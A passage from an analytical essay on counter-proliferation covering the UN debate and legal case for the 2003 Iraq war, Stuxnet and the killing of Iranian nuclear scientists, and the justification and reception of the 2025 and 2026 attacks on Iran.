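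On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that his inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. A report that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger was based on forged documents. Blix reported that Iraq had begun to destroy its Al-Samoud 2 missiles, which exceeded the range the UN allowed. He estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months.

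Most of the Council wanted to give him that time. Immediately after Powell's speech, China, Russia and France had called for continued efforts to reach a political settlement (RFE/RL, 2003). Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, said that only the inspectors could judge whether Iraq was complying, and asked Washington to give them its information. Cameroon's minister found the American evidence troubling and suggested that the inspectors needed time to use it. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, compared further delay to the League of Nations' failure to stop aggressors in the 1930s.

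The United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution on 24 February and later added a deadline of 17 March. Only Bulgaria openly supported it. President Jacques Chirac said on 10 March that France would vote against it, and a week later the sponsors withdrew it without a vote. Blair blamed the French threat of a veto, but the sponsors had never secured the nine votes they needed.

The Council's members therefore agreed that Iraq must not have these weapons and that it had broken its obligations, but most did not accept that the danger was urgent enough for war while inspectors were working. In *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, Roe (2008) divided securitization into a stage of identification, when an audience accepts that something is a threat, and a stage of mobilization, when it approves extraordinary means. Roe was writing about Britain, but in the Council the case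 for war passed only the first stage.

The American government based its case on the Security Council's resolutions, which gave the Council a claim to decide what those resolutions required. E-International Relations' *Review* of a book on Iraq and securitization describes how a speaker's justification can create rules that the speaker must then follow. Powell warned the Council that it would become irrelevant if it let Iraq defy it, but ignoring the Council's judgement was also likely to weaken it.

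### The revival argument

The American doctrine of pre-emption played little part in the formal legal case. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised that international law recognised no right to use force against a threat that was not imminent. Both governments relied instead on three Security Council resolutions, in an argument that had the following steps:

1. Resolution 678, of November 1990, authorised states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to free it and to restore peace and security in the area.
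2. Resolution 687, of April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire and required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. It suspended the authority to use force but did not cancel it.
3. A material breach by Iraq removed the basis of the ceasefire, so the authority in Resolution 678 revived.
4. Resolution 1441 declared that Iraq was in material breach and would commit another if it made false declarations and failed to co-operate. Iraq had done both.

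There was some precedent for citing Resolution 678 to justify war in 2003. The United States, Britain and France bombed Iraq in January 1993, and the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said they had a mandate under the resolution. The United States and Britain used similar reasoning for their air strikes of December 1998, but Russia and China rejected it.

Critics replied that the Council had authorised force in 1990 to free Kuwait, not to invade Iraq and replace its government twelve years later. They also argued that because the Council had set the ceasefire terms, it was for the Council to decide how to respond when Iraq broke them. Otherwise any member of the old coalition could restart the war whenever it judged that Iraq had broken the terms.

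The two sides also disagreed about Resolution 1441, which required the Council to meet and "consider the situation" after a report of further violations. Goldsmith argued that this required only a discussion, since the members could have required a new decision but had not. His opponents questioned the purpose of a discussion if any state could go to war whatever the Council concluded. On the day of the vote, the American ambassador had assured other members that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity" about the use of force, but he added that it did not stop a state from acting to enforce earlier resolutions.

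The members had agreed on the wording because each side could read it in its own way. But the critics' reading is more convincing, because under it the required meeting has a purpose and silence does not count as permission to invade. Most international lawyers who wrote about the war rejected the revival argument, and in 2004 the secretary-general, Kofi Annan, called the invasion illegal.

On 7 March 2003 Goldsmith advised Blair that a reasonable case could be made for relying on Resolution 1441, but that a second resolution would be the safest course. Ten days later, with no second resolution expected, he told Parliament in a short written answer that the authority to use force existed, and left out his earlier reservations. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned because she believed the war was a crime of aggression.

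### The British Parliament

British governments could legally go to war without asking Parliament, but Blair gave the House of Commons a vote on 18 March, two days before the invasion. About 45,000 British troops were already in place or on their way. MPs first rejected an amendment declaring that the case for war had not been made, by 396 votes to 217. The 217 included 139 members of Blair's Labour Party. MPs then approved "all means necessary" to disarm Iraq by 412 to 149.

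The public was harder to win over. Hundreds of thousands of people had marched against the war in London in February. In a poll taken just before the Commons debate, only about a quarter of respondents said they would support British involvement if the inspectors found no proof and the Security Council did not vote for war. Roe argued that the public can give a leader moral support by agreeing that something is a threat, but that Parliament's formal support for the means of dealing with it was more important. Events support his argument, since Blair went to war with Parliament's approval despite widespread opposition.

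Some members of Parliament who approved the war wanted to preserve the alliance with Washington or to avoid bringing down their own prime minister, so the vote did not show that they believed every claim about Iraq. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary who resigned from the cabinet the day before the vote, told the Commons that Iraq probably had no weapon able to devastate a city. He had seen secret intelligence, so ministers with access to such material could reach a different conclusion from Blair's.

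Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, refused to present Iraq the way Blair did, and Germany stayed out of the war. A conference paper, *To Securitize or Not to Securitize* (2024), attributes the difference to the two leaders' individual choices. Schröder also faced an election in September 2002, and German voters strongly opposed the war.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction. Its first head, David Kay, resigned in January 2004 and told the Senate that "we were almost all wrong". His successor, Charles Duelfer, published the group's main report that autumn.

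| Subject | Powell, 5 February 2003 | UN inspectors, by 7 March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | At least seven mobile factories | Inspected suspect vehicles, found no banned activity | No mobile factories; programme abandoned in the mid-1990s |
| Chemical weapons | 100 to 500 tons of agent | A few empty warheads; old stocks unaccounted for | Stockpile destroyed in 1991; a few old shells left |
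| Aluminium tubes | Probably for uranium centrifuges | Probably for ordinary rockets | For ordinary rockets |
| Nuclear programme | Attempt to rebuild under way | No sign of revival | Ended in 1991 and not restarted |
| Missiles | Some exceeded the UN range limit; up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles hidden | Confirmed the excess range; destruction begun | Confirmed plans for longer-range missiles; no Scud-type missiles left |

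The report did conclude that Saddam had wanted to end UN sanctions and keep enough expertise to rebuild some of his weapons later. He was more worried about Iran than about the United States, and preferred Iran to remain unsure whether he still had them. Supporters of the war cited these intentions to argue that it was still justified. But a wish to rearm one day was a much weaker reason to invade in March 2003 than the arsenal Powell had described, and the inspections were an obstacle to rearming.

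Several of Powell's human sources also turned out to be unreliable. His eyewitness to the mobile factories, an engineer code-named "Curveball", had talked to German intelligence, and American officials had never properly questioned him. He admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up. Another of Powell's four sources on the factories was a defector whom American military intelligence had already identified as a fabricator in 2002. The al-Qaeda prisoner who described Iraqi training in poisons withdrew his account in 2004 and said he had invented it under abuse in Egyptian custody.

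### Why the weak evidence was believed

Iraq had given people good reasons to distrust it. It had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA before 1991, and for four years after the Gulf War it denied having biological weapons. Powell reminded the Council that when inspectors first searched Iraq's main nuclear facilities in 1991, they had found no evidence of a weapons programme. Intelligence agencies had underestimated Iraq then and did not want to do so again. French and German intelligence, and Blix, also suspected in 2002 that Iraq still had some banned weapons.

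Observers can reasonably interpret ambiguous evidence in light of someone's record. Suppose a certain kind of truck is twice as likely to be parked beside a bunker that holds chemical shells as beside one that does not. An observer who was already 80 per cent sure that a bunker held shells should be about 89 per cent sure after seeing a photograph of the truck beside it. An observer who started at 10 per cent should be only about 18 per cent sure. The same photograph could therefore rationally seem almost conclusive to observers in Washington and unconvincing to observers elsewhere.

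The mistake was to use Iraq's record to dismiss evidence that pointed the other way. When inspectors found clean bunkers at Taji, Powell took this as a sign that Iraq had been warned. When chemical plants looked civilian, he called them "infrastructure with a built-in alibi". Iraq might have cleaned the bunkers, but inspectors would find clean bunkers every time if Iraq had no banned weapons, and only some of the time if it did. Each empty site should therefore have made the accusation at least slightly less likely to be true. After several hundred inspections, many at places American intelligence had suggested, the combined effect should have been considerable.

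Powell's use of Hussein Kamel shows how selective the case for war had become. Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, had run the weapons programmes and defected to Jordan in 1995. Powell credited his defection with exposing Iraq's production of the nerve agent VX, but did not mention that Kamel had also told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons after the Gulf War. *Newsweek* reported this before the invasion, with little effect. Blair told the Commons on 18 March that it was "palpably absurd" to think Saddam had destroyed the weapons on his own initiative.

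Saddam had more or less given up his weapons of mass destruction in 1991, but hardly anyone believed it, and that was partly his own fault. Iraq had destroyed much of the material in secret, without inspectors or proper records, because it was still trying to hide how much it had made. It therefore could not prove later that the weapons were gone. Libya, which confessed at the end of 2003, could prove its good faith by handing over its equipment, but Iraq had almost nothing left to hand over except its missiles.

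## How have sabotage and assassination been used against nuclear programmes?

After the search of Iraq found no stockpiles, President Bush would have struggled to win support for another war over suspected weapons. But Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz was growing, and Israel was pressing for a strike on it. According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), which draws on the journalists David Sanger and Kim Zetter, Bush wanted an alternative to backing an Israeli attack or relying on negotiations that might fail, and the US Strategic Command suggested a cyber operation.

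Secret attacks on nuclear programmes go back at least to 1943, when Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up equipment that made heavy water for German nuclear research. In 1979 a bomb damaged reactor parts in a French port before they could be shipped to Iraq, and Israel was reportedly responsible. In *Sand in the gears*, Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025) define sabotage as "the weaponization of friction to degrade the performance of systems from within". They use "friction" to mean the technical faults and quarrels that slow any organisation. A new nuclear programme has plenty of both because it needs rare parts, scarce experts and many years of political support. They doubt that sabotage alone can stop a determined government, because such a government can replace the parts and find other suppliers.

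### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz by changing how fast they spun, while showing the operators old recordings of normal readings. Sanger's sources said the planners hoped the Iranians would blame bad parts or their own incompetence. Security researchers discovered the software in 2010.

Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted making Stuxnet. Sanger reported in 2012, from interviews with officials, that the two countries had built it together in an operation code-named Olympic Games, which began under President Bush and expanded under President Obama. In *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures*, Roscini (2014) still considered the evidence circumstantial at best. It has since become stronger. The FBI investigated who had told reporters about the operation, which it probably would not have done if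 the story were invented, and in 2016 James Cartwright, a retired American general, pleaded guilty to lying to the investigators.

The usual estimate of the damage, about 1,000 centrifuges, comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). They inferred it from IAEA inspection reports. One part of the plant had 18 cascades, or linked groups, of 164 centrifuges each. In June 2009, 12 of these were enriching uranium. By November only six were, and the February 2010 report showed that Iran had disconnected centrifuges in 11. Around that time Iran replaced some 1,000 machines, more than a tenth of those installed.

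Iranian centrifuges often broke even without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10 per cent might fail in a year, which at a plant the size of Natanz would be about 220 in three months. Losing 1,000 over a few months was therefore unusual. Albright and colleagues considered whether faulty manufacture was to blame, but thought it did not explain why the machines had taken so long to fail. They also could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet was written to attack. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". Less than a week earlier, the head of Iran's atomic agency had claimed that his staff caught the virus before it did any harm.

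Estimates of the delay vary much more than estimates of the damage. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, suggested that Stuxnet might have set Iran back five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) called the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". Inspectors' figures showed that the plant's performance had improved every year, including when Stuxnet was supposedly damaging it. Barzashka thought the attack might even have helped Iran, which tightened its security while other governments believed the programme was in trouble.

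Rising output does not prove that Stuxnet failed, because, as Barzashka acknowledged, the plant might have grown faster without it. Lindsay, a political scientist, concluded that at best it caused "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". According to a Cato Institute article that quotes him, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. A delay of some months fits both the broken centrifuges and the growing stockpile, but a five-year delay is hard to believe. The Hertie School's *Stuxnet revisited*, an announcement of a later talk by Lindsay, summarises his view that Stuxnet affected ideas about cyber war more than it affected Iranian enrichment.

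Lindsay also argued that such weapons slightly favour strong states over weak ones, because a complex attack takes so much skill and preparation. But Iran developed its own cyber forces after Stuxnet. Aanonsen describes a 2012 attack that destroyed data on more than 35,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and another that disrupted American banks. Some analysts see the bank attack as revenge for Stuxnet, and others as a response to sanctions.

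Later saboteurs at Natanz seem to have preferred explosives. In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. An explosion and blackout followed in April 2021. Aanonsen classes the 2021 attack as a cyber operation, but Rovner and colleagues write that Israel used plastic explosives. They take this as evidence that older methods work better when the aim is destruction. Within a week of the 2021 attack, Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, its highest level yet.

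### The killing of scientists

Israel's first known campaign of this kind targeted German engineers who were building rockets, not nuclear weapons, for Egypt. Heinz Krug, who supplied the project from Munich, disappeared in September 1962. That November a parcel bomb killed five people at an Egyptian rocket factory, and another badly injured a German scientist's secretary. In 1963 a Swiss court convicted an Israeli agent and an Austrian accomplice of threatening the daughter of one of the engineers.

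Yahya al-Mashad, an Egyptian physicist who worked on Iraq's nuclear programme, was murdered in a Paris hotel in June 1980. Later accounts that rely on Israeli sources attribute the murder to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, but French prosecutors never brought anyone to trial.

The attacks in Iran began thirty years later.

| Date | Target | Attack | Evidence of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
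| January 2010 | Masoud Alimohammadi, physicist | Killed by a bomb on a motorcycle | Iran hanged a man who had confessed on television to working for Mossad |
| November 2010 | Majid Shahriari, nuclear engineer | Killed by a bomb on his car | Iran blamed Israel and the United States; no public proof |
| November 2010 | Fereydoon Abbasi, physicist | Wounded by a bomb on his car | Same day and method as the attack on Shahriari |
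| July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad, electrical engineer | Shot dead | *Der Spiegel* quoted an Israeli intelligence source who attributed it to Mossad |
| January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, an official at Natanz | Killed by a magnetic bomb on his car | American officials told NBC News that Israel had used an Iranian opposition group, which denied it |
| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, head of Iran's suspected weapons work | Shot dead, reportedly with a remote-controlled machine gun | Officials described an Israeli operation to *The New York Times*; a former head of Mossad hinted at it |

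The Iranian confessions are poor evidence. Maziar Ebrahimi, who confessed on television to taking part in the killings, said after his release that interrogators had tortured him. The case against Israel depends more on Israel's motive and record, and on the number of officials who have talked. Ehrami's *Reaching the tipping point of force in counter proliferation* cites a report that Israel discussed a "five-front strategy" against Iran with the United States between 2004 and 2007, which included covert measures. Israel's defence minister, Moshe Ya'alon, said in 2015 that he was not responsible for the life expectancy of Iranian scientists. The United States denied any part in Roshan's death, and no public evidence links it to the killings as closely as to Stuxnet.

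In June 2025 Israel stopped being secretive. At the start of its air campaign against Iran, its military announced that it had killed nine scientists and engineers:

- Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived the bomb of 2010 and later run Iran's atomic agency;
- Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, Amir Hossein Feqhi and Mansour Asgari, physicists;
- Abdolhamid Minouchehr and Ahmad Reza Zolfaghari, specialists in reactors and nuclear engineering;
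- Akbar Motallebizadeh, a chemical engineer;
- Saeed Borji, a materials engineer;
- Ali Bakouei Katrimi, an expert in mechanics.

Isar Tabatabaei-Qomsheh and Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber were among those who died later in the campaign. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press that at least 14 had died in total. Israel struck many of them at home, and some of their relatives and neighbours also died. Sedighi Saber's 17-year-old son died in an earlier attack that his father survived.

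### Does killing scientists work?

Supporters argue that killing a few specialists, for example with a car bomb in Tehran, may prevent an air war that would kill thousands. Very few people know how to turn enriched uranium into a working bomb, and much of what they know comes from experience they have not written down. The killings may also frighten their colleagues into other work.

This argument holds only if the killings replace a war. From 2010 to 2012 they may have helped persuade Israel's government to put off an attack, though sanctions and American pressure also restrained it. In 2025 the killings were part of the start of a war. Israel described the scientists killed that year as Fakhrizadeh's successors, which suggests that his death had not ended the work he led.

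Nobody has published a reliable measurement of how long the killings delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, political scientists who have compiled a record of attacks on nuclear scientists since 1944, wrote in June 2025 that it was unclear how well assassination worked. The growth of Iran's uranium stockpile is a poor test, because several of the victims had no direct role in enrichment. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had stopped its organised weapons programme in 2003, so the killings had no visible progress towards a bomb to interrupt. Zarka claimed that the deaths of 2025 had set Iran back by years, but Britain's foreign secretary, David Lammy, said that strikes could not destroy the knowledge Iran had gained over several decades.

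The political effects are easier to trace. Within a week of Fakhrizadeh's death in 2020, Iran passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20 per cent and threatened to restrict inspections. Parliament was already considering the bill, but the killing helped it pass. Iran began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and reduced inspectors' access in February. Killing a scientist may therefore slow one part of a programme while giving the government a reason to speed up another and restrict inspections.

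### The law on killing a scientist

The legality of such a killing depends first on whether the two states are in an armed conflict. If they are not, human rights law applies, and a state may deliberately kill someone only when nothing else will stop an imminent threat to life. A physicist driving to work poses no such threat, and most governments did not treat Israel and Iran as at war in 2010 or 2020, so under this rule the killings were murder. Israel and the United States deny that the main human rights treaty binds them outside their own territory. Even if they are right, sending agents to kill someone in another country violates that country's sovereignty.

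In an armed conflict, a state may attack enemy soldiers but not civilians, "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A scientist does not lose this protection by working for a defence ministry. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance on direct participation requires a close causal link between a person's act and the harm to the enemy, which weapons research normally lacks. Some of the experts the Committee consulted would make an exception for a person whose knowledge might decide a war, citing nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War.

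Fakhrizadeh may have been a special case, since many reports described him as an officer in Iran's Revolutionary Guards. If he was, an enemy could lawfully have attacked him in wartime. Most of the men killed in June 2025 were university teachers or engineers. Israel's best argument for killing them applies the last-chance argument for bombing reactors to people. It has the same weakness, because it would also let Iran kill Israel's physicists at Dimona. An Iranian missile damaged laboratories at the Weizmann Institute, an Israeli research centre, two days after the first scientists died.

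### The law on cyber sabotage

Roscini examined whether Stuxnet could have been a lawful countermeasure, meaning an otherwise illegal act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. He found several obstacles:

- Only a state that the violation has injured clearly has this right. Iran's nuclear violations did not injure the United States in the legal sense, and Israel was not even a party to the NPT.
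- The injured state must normally demand that the other side stop, give notice and offer to negotiate. Nobody did this before using Stuxnet, although Roscini admitted that a warning would spoil a secret operation.
- The effects should be reversible as far as possible.
- A countermeasure may not involve force.

He thought an attack that physically broke centrifuges was almost certainly a use of force, whether it was carried out with software or a bomb. Self-defence does not excuse such an attack, because making a nuclear weapon is not an armed attack. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and “Preventive Self-Defence”* (2014) reached the same conclusion about an open American strike on Iran.

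Roscini found no basis in existing law for treating cyber attacks more leniently than air strikes, though he took seriously the proposal that the law should do so because cyber attacks are less likely to kill anyone. He also thought Stuxnet was probably too small to count as an armed attack, which would mean that Iran had no right to use force in reply. Sabotage on this scale is therefore attractive to the attacker, even though it is illegal.

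### Secrecy and the target's standing

As with Al Kibar, a government that does not admit an attack does not have to justify it or call the target an outlaw, and the victim is under less pressure to retaliate. Rovner and colleagues point out that a victim that accuses nobody can also quietly rebuild its defences and learn about the saboteur's methods.

Some lawyers treated the quiet response to Stuxnet as a sign that states did not regard it as a use of force. Roscini rejected this because no state had claimed the attack or offered a legal argument for others to accept, the same reason critics gave over Al Kibar. He also pointed out that Iran had protested, calling the sabotage "nuclear terrorism". He suggested that other states were quiet because Iran's neighbours were not sorry to see its programme delayed, the facts were uncertain, and some governments wanted to keep the option of doing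 the same. The first reason depends on Iran's standing, but the other two would apply to almost any country.

If secrecy alone explained the tolerance, other states that denied killing people abroad should have received similar treatment.

| Attack | State blamed | Response in the West |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud al-Mabhouh, Hamas official, Dubai, 2010 | Israel | Britain, Australia and Ireland each expelled an Israeli diplomat over forged passports |
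| Kim Jong-nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, Malaysia, 2017 | North Korea | American sanctions; return to the American terrorism list |
| Sergei Skripal, former Russian spy, England, 2018 (survived) | Russia | More than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian officials; American sanctions |
| Jamal Khashoggi, Saudi journalist, Turkey, 2018 | Saudi Arabia | Sanctions on individual Saudis, but not on the crown prince |
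| Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran, 2020 | Israel | The EU called it a "criminal act" without naming Israel; no sanctions |

Russia and North Korea also denied responsibility, but they faced much harsher consequences than Israel did. Saudi Arabia, which has close ties to Western governments, faced milder consequences than Russia, even though its agents had killed a journalist inside a consulate. In the Dubai case, the three governments objected to the forgery of their passports but not to the murder.

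These comparisons are imperfect. The attackers of Skripal and Kim used banned nerve agents in public places, and Britain was responding to an attack on its own soil. Skripal, Kim and Khashoggi had nothing to do with a weapons programme. Some governments may have tolerated Fakhrizadeh's killing because of his work, and would have objected if Israel had killed an Iranian who did not work on weapons. But if an American ally had lost its chief weapons scientist in the same way, Western governments would almost certainly have done more than deplore the crime.

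In March 2007 the UN Security Council put two of the targets, Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi, on its sanctions list, which froze their assets but did not authorise anyone to harm them. Being listed may have made their deaths easier to excuse, though the four men killed between 2010 and 2012 were not on the list.

Governments outside the West criticised Fakhrizadeh's killing more openly. Russia, China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates condemned it, although the Emirates had established relations with Israel only two months earlier. The Security Council took no action. In June 2025 Israel named the scientists it had killed. Three days after the first deaths, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself and did not mention the scientists. By then Israel could acknowledge such killings without losing Western support, although governments also had more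 urgent things to discuss because of the wider war.

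## How were the attacks on Iran of 2025 and 2026 justified and received?

Israel and the United States attacked Iran openly, and both wrote to the Security Council that they had acted in self-defence, although Iran was not firing on either of them when the attacks began in June 2025 and February 2026. Most international lawyers who commented rejected the claim. Many Western governments declined to judge it, and the Council, which had unanimously condemned Israel over Osirak, condemned neither attack.

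### The two wars

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iranian and American negotiators were due to meet in Oman on 15 June. Israeli aircraft hit nuclear plants, missile sites, air defences, commanders and scientists, and Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities. Israel had no bomb that could reach Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. The United States bombed it on 22 June, along with Natanz and Isfahan. A ceasefire ended the twelve-day war on 24 June.

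The second attack also interrupted negotiations. Oman had just mediated a third round of indirect talks, and diplomats were preparing to meet again in Vienna, according to the United Nations' summary of the Council's emergency session, *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*. On 28 February 2026 the opening American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A strike that day also hit a school in Minab and killed at least 175 people, many of them children, according to Iranian health officials. Iran then fired on Israel and on neighbouring countries that host American bases, according to Security Council Report's *The Middle East Crisis* (2026). Iran also moved to close the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

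A ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding in June did not settle the war. On 1 December 2026 the United States was still blockading Iranian ports, Iran was still trying to control shipping through the strait, and mediators were trying to restart talks, according to Khaleej Times' *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks, despite months-long break* (2026). *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026) reported that Iran refused to discuss its nuclear programme until the United States had lifted the blockade and met its other conditions. President Trump had rejected that plan in September. In the autumn he threatened to bomb a suspected nuclear site at Pickaxe Mountain, according to CBS News' *Negotiation push for U.S.-Iran deal punctuated by threats to resume fighting*.

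### The official grounds

*Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025) brought Israel's case, written by Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar, to the Council on the fifth day of the 2025 war. Sa'ar made two separate legal arguments. He first argued that the threat was imminent, writing that "reliable intelligence", which he did not describe, showed Iran speeding up secret weapons work, and that this was "the last window of opportunity" to stop it. He also argued that Israel and Iran were already in an "ongoing armed conflict", because Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024 and supplied weapons to groups that attacked Israel, such as Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis. Sa'ar also cited the Board's new finding as evidence that Iran could not be trusted.

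The United States relied on collective self-defence, the right to help another state defend itself. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), it said it had acted to remove a threat to Israel, but it did not call the threat imminent. Much of the letter was about Iran's character. The United States argued that "this rogue regime" had spent four decades violating the Charter and "the norms of civilized nations", so nobody had reason to believe what it said about its nuclear intentions. "Rogue" had been a political label without legal standing, but the United States used it here to support a legal claim. Nineteenth-century lawyers had used the phrase "civilized nations" for the states they thought entitled to full rights.

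Both governments wrote again on 10 March 2026, ten days after the second war began. In its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the US Mission to the United Nations described the attack as "the latest stage" of an ongoing armed conflict. It argued that any judgement of imminence had to consider Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct", starting with the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. It listed keeping the Strait of Hormuz open as one purpose of the attack, although Iran moved to close the strait only afterwards. In its letter, which Meletis (2026) quotes at length in *The attack on Iran at the UN*, Israel again said that it had been about to lose its chance, because Iran's nuclear and missile programmes would soon have been beyond the reach of an effective strike.

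Neither letter cited regime change as a legal ground, and no government could easily do so, because the Charter protects every member's political independence. Regime change was still part of the attackers' message. In its letter, Israel hoped that a weaker regime might help Iranians "free themselves from the chains of tyranny". In the Council, the American ambassador repeated President Trump's words to the Iranian people, "Your freedom is at hand", and Iran's ambassador replied that both attackers had openly stated their aim of changing the regime. Washington's formal list of objectives was narrower, covering Iran's missiles, missile factories, navy and other security infrastructure, and its path to a nuclear weapon. That list alone does not easily explain the killing of the head of state on the first day.

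Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, by the law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, collects several other reasons that American leaders gave. Trump said that Iran was "going to attack first". Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, suggested that Iran might have retaliated against American troops if Israel had attacked alone. By this account, the United States attacked Iran to prevent it from responding to an attack by an American ally. Rubio later retreated from this. The White House's report to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack.

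In April, the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, settled on the argument that the war was "only the latest round of an ongoing international armed conflict". The Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) reproduces his statement. Lewis and Zengerle reported that he considered it unnecessary to assess whether an Iranian attack had been imminent.

### What inspectors and intelligence agencies had found

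Before the first attack, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched a little further. No other country without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to that level, and Iran had no convincing civilian use for so much of it. These facts were alarming, and Israel could establish them without secret intelligence. The disagreement was over whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon.

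In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not restarted the weapons programme he had suspended in 2003. When reporters reminded Trump of this in June, he answered, "I don't care what she said." The IAEA had reported in May that it had no credible indications that Iran was then running an organised, undeclared weapons programme, but that it could not give an assurance that Iran's activities were entirely peaceful. A few days into the war, its director general, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make a bomb.

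Israel could still have been right, since its spies might have learned something that inspectors could not see or that was newer than Gabbard's testimony. But an attacker that bases a claim of imminence on secret intelligence is asking other governments to take its word, as they had been asked to do over Iraq. In September, Israel's *Operation "Rising Lion" and the Iranian nuclear program and ballistic missiles threat* (2025), a paper for the Conference on Disarmament, promised a "substantiated account" and still described the threat as "existential and imminent".

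The case for attacking was weaker in 2026 because the first attack had done so much damage. Trump had said it "obliterated" the enrichment sites. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* quotes Rubio saying shortly before the second war that Iran was "not enriching right now", although he thought it wanted to. It also quotes the head of the US National Counterterrorism Center, who resigned on 17 March and wrote that Iran had "posed no imminent threat to our nation".

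Iran's defenders exaggerated as well. Russia's ambassador told the Council that IAEA reports had never suggested work on nuclear weapons, but the agency concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003.

### Reactions by group

| Group | June and July 2025 | February and March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| G7 members | Joint statement affirmed Israel's right to defend itself | Canada supported the attack; Germany and Japan did not judge its legality; France and later Italy disputed it; Britain said it had played no role |
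| Other European governments | Mostly called for restraint | Spain called the attack illegal; Belgium said it broke the rules but served global security; Albania and Ukraine supported it |
| Russia and China | Condemned the Israeli and American strikes | Condemned the attack |
| Gulf Arab states | Condemned Israel's attack, then Iran's missile strike on an American base in Qatar | Condemned Iran's attacks on their territory |
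| Non-aligned and other developing states | The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa, called the strikes illegal without naming the attackers | Pakistan and Colombia criticised the attack; the African Union condemned both sides |
| Security Council | Adopted no resolution | Condemned Iran's retaliation, 13–0, with 2 abstentions |

Some governments friendly to Israel and the United States came close to admitting that the attacks were illegal. In June 2025 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that Israel was doing the "dirty work" for everyone. In 2026 he said that classifying events under international law would have little effect, and that "this is not the time to lecture our partners and allies". The Belgian foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, acknowledged that the operation did not comply with the norms, but said they had to be weighed against "the principle of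 reality". The Dutch foreign minister said that international law was not the only applicable framework, "given the murderous nature of the Iranian regime".

Shany and Cohen argue that such leaders were not simply afraid of Trump. After the Iranian government killed many thousands of protesters in January 2026, they argue, many observers no longer saw it as "a legitimate international actor". That loss of legitimacy probably explains part of the difference between European reactions to the two wars, but hardly all of it, because several of the same governments had been mild in June 2025, before the massacre, when the G7 had already called Iran the main source of instability in the region.

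The Gulf states changed their position much more than the Europeans did. Saudi Arabia denounced Israel's "blatant" aggression against "brotherly" Iran in 2025. In 2026, as Iranian missiles and drones fell on the Gulf, Bahrain's ambassador, speaking for six Gulf governments, held Iran fully responsible for those attacks. The Arab League's observer criticised both sides. He pointed out that Israel claimed to be stopping an Iranian bomb while refusing to join the NPT or open its own plants to inspectors.

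### Votes in the Council, and 1981

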